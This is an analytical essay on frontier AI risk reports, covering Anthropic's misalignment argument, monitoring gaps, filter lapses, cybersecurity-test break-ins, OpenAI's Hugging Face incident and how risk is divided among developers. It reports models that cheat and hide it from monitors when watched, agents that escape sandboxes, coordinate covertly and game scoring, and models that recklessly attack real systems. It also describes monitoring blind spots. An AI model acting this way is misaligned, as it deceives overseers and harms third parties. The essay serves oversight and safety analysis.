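The table shows a rise in the rating for automated R&D, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low". The most likely explanation is that Anthropic revised its February rating in the meantime. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and wrote in May that it expected the public version to change.

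The difference between "very low" and "low" is hard to interpret. thezvi doubts that the terms are strictly defined, and would himself lean towards "medium" for misalignment. Even Anthropic has mixed them up. Its system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, originally rated alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, and seven weeks later published a company-wide rating of "low".

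### The argument about misalignment

The misalignment section is the most formal part of the August report. The report, as quoted by thezvi, calls a model's computation misaligned if it can affect what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The definition includes computation that nobody can see.

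Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether the company already has reason to think it exists. It sorts the unknown kind again by how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it ought to turn up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that testers might never create them. The risk from each kind is a product of three terms:

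risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

*P* is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum over known, unknown pervasive, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. thezvi points out that this is only an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the result depends entirely on the estimates.

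Those estimates come from a series of numbered claims, which Anthropic words as follows or very nearly so:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (*P*) | Harm (*H*) | Fraction not prevented (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

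The calculation covers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Claim 7 is that these eight pathways are enough to consider. Claim 8 is that somebody is unlikely to make a model misaligned on purpose, so the rest of the argument covers only accidental misalignment.

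The case for Claim 3 shows how Anthropic assesses one of the terms. Anthropic has four lines of evidence that its models are free of severe pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier Claude models, experiments in which staff tried to train misaligned models, how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Combining them like this is reasonable if they are largely independent, but four lines that all relied on the same information would be no more convincing than one.

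### How much depends on covert abilities

All four lines rely on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are, roughly, abilities to plan and act against the people overseeing them without leaving signs those people would notice. A clean record from earlier models is reassuring only if those models couldn't have hidden their misbehaviour, and the same is true of a clean alignment assessment.

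Claim 1 also supports other parts of the argument. Claim 2 assumes that the known misalignment is about as bad as it looks. Claim 5 requires monitors to notice when a model starts doing something harmful. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing, would do 100 units of harm if nothing stopped it, and would get past the safeguards 40% of the time. The risk is 0.01 × 100 × 0.4, or 0.4 units. Now suppose the model can hide what it is doing. Tests that found no misalignment are then much weaker evidence, so the chance that it exists might be 10%, and it might get past the safeguards 90% of the time. The risk becomes 9 units, more than 20 times as high, although the harm the model could do hasn't changed. Engineers call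 a fault that defeats several protections at once a common cause, and a developer that estimates each term separately before multiplying them can miss it.

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of covert behaviour. They struggle to reason without writing their reasoning down, keep things out of that written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only at well-chosen moments. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests. He takes some reassurance from Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal activity.

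An experiment in the August report shows why his objection matters. Staff trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for high scores. On a set of impossible coding tasks it cheated often, but much less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour there. When told that someone would check, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. In settings without a score, it still seemed well behaved. The experiment shows that current training methods can produce a model that behaves best when it thinks someone is checking. It is not evidence that released models do the same, because staff caused this behaviour on purpose and could read the model's reasoning about it.

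The written reasoning is also a less reliable guide than Anthropic intended. Developers avoid rewarding or penalising a model for its reasoning, because this could teach it to write what graders reward. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let the reasoning influence the reward in an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. As thezvi reads the report, Anthropic thinks this made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, but found no sign that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed nearly all such errors, but then found more.

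Claim 5, that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm, also depends heavily on monitoring. Anthropic's main argument is that a model would have to attempt something harmful many times to succeed, so monitors would catch it at least once. With 20 attempts, the chance of catching at least one would be about 99% if each had an independent 20% chance of detection, but zero if all 20 fell into the same blind spot.

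Anthropic's monitoring had several blind spots in August. A monitor built on Opus 4.6 examined all the recorded reasoning from the agent software that staff used most, but only 5% of the rest that involved tools. A monitor built on Opus 4.8 checked a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding software. A further stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps and that there were simple ways to turn the monitoring off. It adds that Mythos 5 and Model 2 didn't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones, which is reassuring only if they weren't hiding what they knew. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the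 company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, so Claim 5 is probably stronger now.

Claim 6 is the least convincing part of the argument. The claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't discovered. If a model were misaligned across a wide range of its work and nobody had noticed, the monitoring must already have failed, which is why thezvi rejects the claim. Without Claim 6, the conclusion is justified only if Claim 3 is right that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

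Anthropic believes its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low", but says it chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. thezvi points out a simpler reason for the higher rating. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. So by its own reasoning, Anthropic couldn't have rated the total "very low" without a stronger case for Claim 8.

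### Are eight pathways enough?

The most basic objection is to Claim 7. Anthropic listed eight pathways by which misalignment could cause a catastrophe and explained how it would deal with each, but good plans for those eight are weak evidence about dangers that aren't on the list. thezvi compares this with testing a model on the examples used to train it. The plans would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had designed its safeguards before seeing the eight pathways.

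He also finds several of the pathways cartoonish because they require a model that schemes like a villain. He thinks most of the harm in the OpenAI failures that led to the Hugging Face attack was a side effect of agents pursuing something else.

Anthropic responds that it has to set priorities, so it concentrates on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research. It also monitors for more than the listed pathways, looking for deception, sabotage of assigned tasks, weakened security and attempts to avoid oversight, whatever they might lead to. This reasonably addresses unforeseen routes to catastrophe that begin with recognisably bad behaviour, but not those that begin with behaviour nobody thought to look for. For those, thezvi suggests that monitors should also flag anything they can't explain.

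Anthropic has also changed how it treats mistakes. In February, it included the possibility that models would cause catastrophic damage through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. It excluded "honest mistakes" in its April update on Mythos Preview and again in August. The misalignment rating rose even though the threat model had narrowed. The April wording still covers harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action, whether or not the model intends it, which partly answers the complaint about villains. But a well-meaning agent that wrecks a critical system through carelessness now falls outside this threat model, and none of the other three threat models is designed to cover it.

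### Why is there no rating for cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are the most conspicuous omission from the four threat models. thezvi calls this odd, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough by itself. Leaving them out fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, but it would be harder to defend under California's SB 53, where a costly enough cyberattack by an unsupervised AI could count as catastrophic.

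Leaving out cyber risk also makes the ratings depend, strangely, on who initiates an attack. If Claude broke into a network on its own initiative, the incident would bear on the misalignment rating, which rose because of such incidents. The same break-in at a criminal's request would do the same damage but bear on none of the four ratings, because the misalignment threat model excludes intentional misuse and the only misuse Anthropic rates separately involves chemical and biological weapons. System cards can cover the models' hacking abilities, but they don't assess the risk across all the company's models and users.

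### Changing the thresholds

Even with Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy still ties certain safeguards to capability thresholds. For example, by the time its models reach the threshold for automating AI research, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. Critics therefore care how Anthropic words the thresholds, and it reworded two of them as its models were approaching them.

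In February the threshold for AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic said this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall speed at which AI abilities advance. It said it had always meant the second, and that the clarification didn't significantly change the policy. Doubling the overall speed is probably harder, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

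In May the company reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". thezvi says the new threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks that is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about models that help in other ways.

He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, because otherwise it would never dare to make strict ones. But he objects to relaxing them just before a model's release, when the company has a strong incentive to decide that a rule was badly written. A threshold is meant to settle in advance what the company will do. He would rather developers honoured a threshold even when they believed that crossing it was harmless.

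Anthropic has a reasonable case for rewriting thresholds it found too vague to apply. It also regards a doubling of AI progress as an early warning, not the catastrophe itself. It most fears a runaway process in which AI research automates itself and produces the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in scale within a year. But a warning has to come early to be useful, which is a reason to choose the reading of the threshold that is easier to meet.

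The practical effect on safeguards may have been small so far. thezvi believes Anthropic moved the goalposts on biology with Mythos 5, but he also calls its filters on biological questions draconian. He expects leading developers to ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act on a serious danger even if it falls short of a threshold. If he is right, outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's plans from its general judgement than from the wording of its policy.

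### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, like Anthropic's original policy, rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level also covers development, so its rules can apply before OpenAI releases a model, but the company still assesses models one by one.

Unlike a periodic report, a framework of this kind has the advantage of forcing a decision at a definite moment. A Risk Report might come out months after staff have started using a dangerous model. But a rule that applies only when a new model crosses a threshold won't reveal that a filter has stopped working on an old one.

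thezvi expected OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the August Risk Report to be its account of what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack. An investigation like that can go deeper into staff decisions and failed safeguards than a general report. But it begins with a failure that somebody has already noticed, so it can't show how the rest of the company's safeguards are holding up. For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the broader published view comes from outside, in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

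Anthropic now combines periodic reports with a check on each important model before its staff can use it widely. For Model 2, it began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. These checks are short and consist mainly of discussions among the people responsible. Much of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, because the final version has only just finished training. thezvi argues that the main review should happen at this stage, since internal use may pose the greatest danger. This would keep a finished model idle while the assessors worked, a delay that Anthropic has so far accepted only in part.

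## Which products and deployments does the risk come from?

A company that rates its overall risk "low" still has to decide which safeguards to improve first, so it needs to know how much of the risk comes from each deployment channel (each way people or software reach its models). A model can be much more dangerous in one channel than in another because channels differ in their users, their safeguards, and how much the developer can see of what happens.

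### The channels

Anthropic's channels are the best documented. The table mostly describes them as Anthropic did in its February report. The row on contractors is based on The Next Web's account of arrangements that lasted until April 2026.

| Channel | Who has access | Main safeguards | What Anthropic can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The general public | Training to refuse harmful requests; real-time filters on the more capable models | Conversations as the filters check them; reports from users |
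| Programming interface | Businesses and programmers, and through them their own customers | The same, plus checks on customers who retrain a model | Requests and answers, but not everything a customer's product does with them |
| Cloud resellers | Customers of Amazon and Google | The same filters | Whether the filters block a standard set of test prompts |
| Customers exempt from filters | Users whom Anthropic has vetted | Vetting and security requirements | Use of the model, through continued monitoring; leaked access keys |
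| Government version | People with US Secret or Top Secret clearances | Government vetting and isolated networks | Probably little, because of the isolation |
| Contractors | About 50,000 people hired through outside vendors | Screening by the vendors | Raw transcripts, but no record of suspicious conversations |
| Internal agents | Staff, and the agents they start | Monitoring and security controls | Potentially everything, though monitoring has had gaps |
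| Test environments | Staff and outside testing firms | Isolation from the internet | Full transcripts, if somebody reads them |

Even within the app, protection varies by model. In February, the real-time filters covered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, among others, but not the less capable Haiku 4.5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5, the version for general use, additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

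The filters act during a conversation. Anthropic had also planned to analyse conversations afterwards, using slower, more accurate tools to look for people who had got past the filters. By February it had lowered the priority of this work because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It therefore probably knew more about what its filters blocked than about what they missed.

Exempt customers get an unfiltered model because the filters would obstruct legitimate work. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees at large organisations rather than to whole organisations. Exempt users are few compared with the public, but any of them, or anyone who stole one of their access keys, could ask questions that the filters would block for other users. Anthropic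 considered such abuse unlikely, though not implausible, and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

The government version, Claude Gov, could reach far more people. Anthropic was willing to provide it without filters to as many authorised users as it had capacity to serve, and noted that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. Government vetting is probably good protection against a lone terrorist, but it is weaker against a trusted insider.

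### Versions that refuse less

A developer can also change the model itself to suit a channel. For example, Anthropic lightly retrained Claude Gov to refuse fewer requests in classified work. In tests, it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, and sometimes went further than Anthropic had intended. Its results for deception and sabotage barely changed.

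Anthropic concluded that Claude Gov raised no specific concern about sabotage, but acknowledged that the model's extra cooperation might matter for misuse. Its discussion of weapons misuse covered Claude Gov by describing who could get access. This is reasonable if the vetting works, but the case for this product then depends almost entirely on restricting access.

Anthropic also makes a version with reduced refusals for its own testers, who use it to measure how much help a criminal could get from a stolen model and to produce training data for the filters. This version almost never refuses, even when its instructions tell it to. When it was told in its instructions that it had already copied itself out of the company, it cooperated significantly more than the ordinary model. Anthropic found no sign that it was deliberately underperforming in tests, and its scores for deception and sabotage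 rose only modestly.

If this version were in the public app, it would be the easiest of Anthropic's models to misuse. But Anthropic generally keeps it out of its coding tools and doesn't use it for ordinary advice, so few people use it and it has few opportunities to sabotage anything. A system card's results for the standard model would understate the hazard from either version and wouldn't show who can use them.

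### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first deployed models with its biological-weapons filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, the 50,000 people with access produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Many of the vendors that screened them had no process that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

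The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. As a result, suspicious conversations never reached a reviewer, and nobody could find them later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though the information in a handful of conversations could have been used for both good and bad purposes.

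The review is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the 378. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors. If one of the 378 transcripts had come from such an attacker, the random sample would have had only an 8% chance of including it. The review would also have missed anything Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. This fits its view that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Even so, Anthropic raised its February rating for known weapons because of the discovery, and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely.

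A capability test couldn't have revealed the gap, because the model was working as intended. Testing the strength of the filters wouldn't have revealed it either. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new, general method of getting past the filters, and on average more than 100 people a month have tried. But these researchers use an access point set up for the programme, so their results only measure how well the filters work when they are on.

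Anthropic needed to test its filters by asking a forbidden question from a contractor's account. It already regularly sent identical prompts to its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to see whether the filters blocked the same content. But its February assessment left out the contractors' platforms, as it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An inventory of every route to the models would have been more useful here than another test.

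In the February report, Anthropic also assumed that powerful, publicly known ways past its filters would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered a filter failure that let harmful answers through to be worse than a day when such a method was available, and expected failures to be rare. The gap contradicts this assumption, because the filters on the contractors' platforms were off every day for eleven months.

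### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's second failure involved models attacking computer systems without anyone intending them to. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across 141,006 test runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

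In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model caused the third. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic had also left off the filters and monitoring that protect its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

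The count has since risen to four. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports that its first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. One of these, from January, showed an early version of Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no other incident as severe.

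Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models explained away evidence that the internet was real and acted recklessly to finish the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

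A model test could have revealed this recklessness. Anthropic has since built one, a simulated exercise that can't be solved inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had never run an exercise like this before the incidents, and its pre-release checks did not show how severe the problem was. Testing the model also would not have exposed the open internet connection, without which the recklessness would have done no damage outside the test.

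The same behaviour would probably have been less dangerous in a public product. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Before the later assessment came out, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that outsiders could not evaluate a similar claim about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine one of the cases.

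The incidents also weaken the case for internal deployment. thezvi points out that Anthropic relies on its monitoring to detect a model misbehaving inside the company, but it didn't notice these break-ins until another company's accident prompted it to check.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own incident on 21 July. No customer could use the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, as Anthropic had done. Anthropic's models had found an open connection, but OpenAI's agents got around controls designed to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

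Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, closed-off environments that should have prevented them from communicating. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

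noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that their apparent motive was to understand how the scoring worked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team saw the unauthorised communication as early as late May, but that nobody escalated it.

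OpenAI was testing the model when the attack happened, so more testing of the usual kind would hardly have helped. A test of one agent would have missed the cooperation among 1,200. OpenAI was already testing many agents together, which could reveal such cooperation, but the environment failed to contain them. OpenAI's best chance of preventing the attack was to act on what its staff had already seen in May.

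A breakdown of OpenAI's risk by public product would have assigned no risk to this model. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it where its agents were attempting cyberattacks.

Other companies' internal deployments could matter just as much. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Casar asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. In his September letter, he complained that the company had answered neither question.

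### A worked example of attribution

All three failures happened in channels closed to the public, but public channels can also be risky. In its threat intelligence report for September 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors, among others. To compare channels, a developer has to estimate how much each one adds to the overall risk.

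For misuse, a simple starting point is the number of harmful requests that get through:

requests let through = exchanges × fraction harmful × fraction of those that the filters miss

Suppose, using invented figures, that an app handles 1 billion exchanges, that 1 exchange in 10 million is a harmful request, and that the filters miss 1 harmful request in 1,000. The app receives 100 harmful requests and lets through 0.1 on average. Now suppose that contractors use the model without filters and make harmful requests at the same rate. Their 133 million exchanges, the only real figure here, would include about 13 harmful requests, all of which would get through. The contractors would account for 12% of the traffic but 99% of the harmful requests that get through.

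The more effective fix is to turn on the existing filters for contractors, which would cut the total from about 13.4 requests to about 0.11. Making the app's filters ten times better would cut it only to 13.3, so a team responsible only for the app could work for a year and barely reduce the company's risk.

But contractors and the public probably make different kinds of requests. Contractors give their names to an employer and spend most of their time on assigned work, so malicious requests may be much rarer among them. Attackers using the app may also keep trying until they get past the filters. The next table, again with invented rates, shows how much these differences matter.

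| Assumption | Let through by the app | Let through to contractors | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups ask alike | 0.1 | 13.3 | 99% |
| Contractors make harmful requests 100 times less often | 0.1 | 0.13 | 57% |
| Contractors make harmful requests 1,000 times less often | 0.1 | 0.013 | 12% |
| Both ask alike, but the app's filters miss 1 in 10 | 10 | 13.3 | 57% |

The app would be the larger source of risk only if contractors made harmful requests at least about 133 times less often than the public. Good vetting might achieve that, but many of Anthropic's vendors lacked it. And if word of the gap had spread, attackers would have had a reason to apply for contractor jobs, which could have sharply raised the rate of harmful requests among contractors.

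The real review was inconclusive. It found no clearly malicious requests among the transcripts that staff read, which suggests that the true number was well below 13. It also found 378 red-teaming transcripts with apparently harmful content. The contractors were asking dangerous questions because it was their job, so a count of harmful requests would make them look far worse than the public. The developer needs to know who meant harm, which is much harder to determine from a transcript.

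Counting requests also treats every answer as equally dangerous. If Anthropic is right that an amateur needs sustained help, 13 answers to 13 people matter much less than 50 answers to one person. A better estimate would count the people who could get prolonged help from an unfiltered model. By that measure, the contractors' conversations are reassuringly short, but an access key stolen from an exempt customer is more worrying than its small share of traffic suggests.

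### Obstacles to attribution

When a customer builds a product on a model, the developer may see a series of ordinary requests but not what the product does. Anthropic's threat intelligence report describes misuse that included a network of fake dating apps for defrauding people and surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. Much of the work on a dating app looks the same whether the app is honest or fraudulent.

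Outside testers create a similar difficulty. Casar (2026) had mentioned one case in an earlier letter to Anthropic. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test the institute was running. The institute could have prevented the harm by containing the agents better, and Anthropic could have prevented it by training a more careful model. An assessment that covers only what Anthropic's staff do would miss this case.

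Risk is also harder to attribute to a product when its model exists in several versions. Customers can retrain some of Anthropic's models on their own data. Anthropic filters that data and automatically checks that the retrained model still refuses harmful requests, but it has turned these checks off in very few cases that it considers especially low-risk. Anthropic also makes different versions of a model during development. The January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which may have behaved differently from the one customers received. Attributing the incident to the released product could therefore be unfair, but leaving it out would understate the risk from developing that product.

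Limited logging can make the riskiest channel look like the safest. The contractors' platforms had no recorded alarms, so an assessor who divided the risk by known incidents would have assigned them none of it. Existing records can also be misleading. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

The hardest problem is a fault that affects several channels. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic closed the route the same day. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic found no theft of model weights or customer data.

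It isn't clear which channel this risk belongs to. Nobody would have obtained the key without the flaw in the contractors' platform, and the key would have been much less dangerous if Mythos Preview had had filters. Fixing either problem would have removed most of the risk, so a developer could attribute nearly all of it to each, and the shares would add up to almost 200%.

Shared suppliers and safeguards cause the same problem. Irregular built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so four different models failed partly because of one firm's work. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. If a company used the same monitor for internal agents, tests and customers' products, the same line of reasoning could make it miss incidents in all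 three.

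## How much of the risk belongs to one developer when rivals have similar models?

When risk is divided between companies, as when it is divided among one company's channels, the shares may not add up to the total. If two developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, a terrorist banned by one can go to the other. Each developer can then truthfully say that closing it alone would not make the world safer, even though closing both would.

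### Marginal and industry-wide risk

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic rates each threat on two measures. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Industry-wide risk, which the company calls "absolute", is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

A company needs the marginal measure to work out what its own decisions would change. For example, if a rival's model answers a class of biology questions just as well, blocking those questions might deprive researchers of a useful tool without stopping any attackers. But a company that looked only at marginal risk could excuse almost any missing safeguard by pointing to a rival that lacked it too. The industry-wide measure removes that excuse because it is the risk if every developer behaved the same way.

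In February, Anthropic gave the same rating on both measures for new chemical and biological weapons, because the rating was based on what the models couldn't do. If a model can't help with an attack, it matters little how many companies have a similar one. The two ratings will probably differ once several companies have models that can help.

Neither measure gives the actual total risk. A careful company with one reckless rival could correctly report that it added little risk and that the world would be fairly safe if every company were like it, even though the rival put everyone in serious danger.

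Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. A new model that looks alarming compared with the models of 2023 might look harmless compared with a rival's latest release. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than total risk, but they object to using competitors as the baseline, which other industries seldom do. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

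### Three ways to divide the same risk

Suppose there are two equal developers, A and B, and the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% with neither of them and 0.5% with either or both (these figures are invented). Together they add 0.4 percentage points, and A's share of that increase depends on the rule for dividing it.

One rule counts only the risk each developer adds when the other is already operating. With B operating, the risk is 0.5% whether or not A exists, so A's share is zero. B's share is zero by the same reasoning, so under this rule nobody is responsible for the 0.4 points. The rule suits a decision that one company makes alone while the other doesn't change what it does. In this example, A's managers would not make next year safer by closing. A regulator can act on both companies at once, so the rule doesn't suit its decisions.

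A regulator could instead attribute the whole 0.4 points to each developer, since either alone would be enough to cause it. The shares then add up to 0.8, twice the real total, so this rule can't be used to divide the total between them. It is better suited to setting a minimum standard that every company must meet, and it resembles how some courts assign liability. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have caused his disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect him.

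The third rule comes from game theory, where it is called the Shapley value. It imagines the developers arriving one after another, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. If A comes first, it adds 0.4 points, and if it comes second, it adds nothing:

A's share = ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.2

B's share is also 0.2, so the shares add up to the real total. Dividing the risk this way suits a cost that the companies must split, such as contributions to a compensation fund, but it would be a bad way to decide who may operate. With ten equal developers, each share would be only 0.04 points, although the total would still be 0.4. If a regulator allowed each company 0.05 points, all ten would pass, while two companies posing the same total risk would both fail.

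The results change if the developers' risks combine differently. The next table keeps the starting risk at 0.1%. The first row repeats the example above. In the second row, each developer separately adds 0.4 percentage points, and in the third, an attacker needs both models. Figures after the first column are in percentage points.

| How the risks combine | Added by both together | What each adds, given the other | Whole charged to each | Shapley value |
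|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model is enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The risks are separate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| An attack needs both models | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Marginal risk can be zero only if the rival's model is a complete substitute, which Williams and colleagues doubt is common. For misuse, bad actors would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. A criminal might know only the more famous model, or struggle to run an open one. The experiments described earlier show that combining two models can help an attacker a great deal.

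Accidents are even less likely to fit the first row, because harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. The same goes for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double the chance for one model, without counting what two escaped models might do together.

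### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Williams and colleagues found a comparison with rivals, stated or implied, in at least six companies' safety frameworks.

| Company and date of framework | What a rival's model could change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
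| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer had a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts rigorously; cause no meaningful rise in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival; share information to support the claim |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google might lower its security if its model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | None specific to rivals |
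| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the attack would not happen without that particular model | None specific to rivals |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models | None specific to rivals |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Amazon counts only help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models | None specific to rivals |

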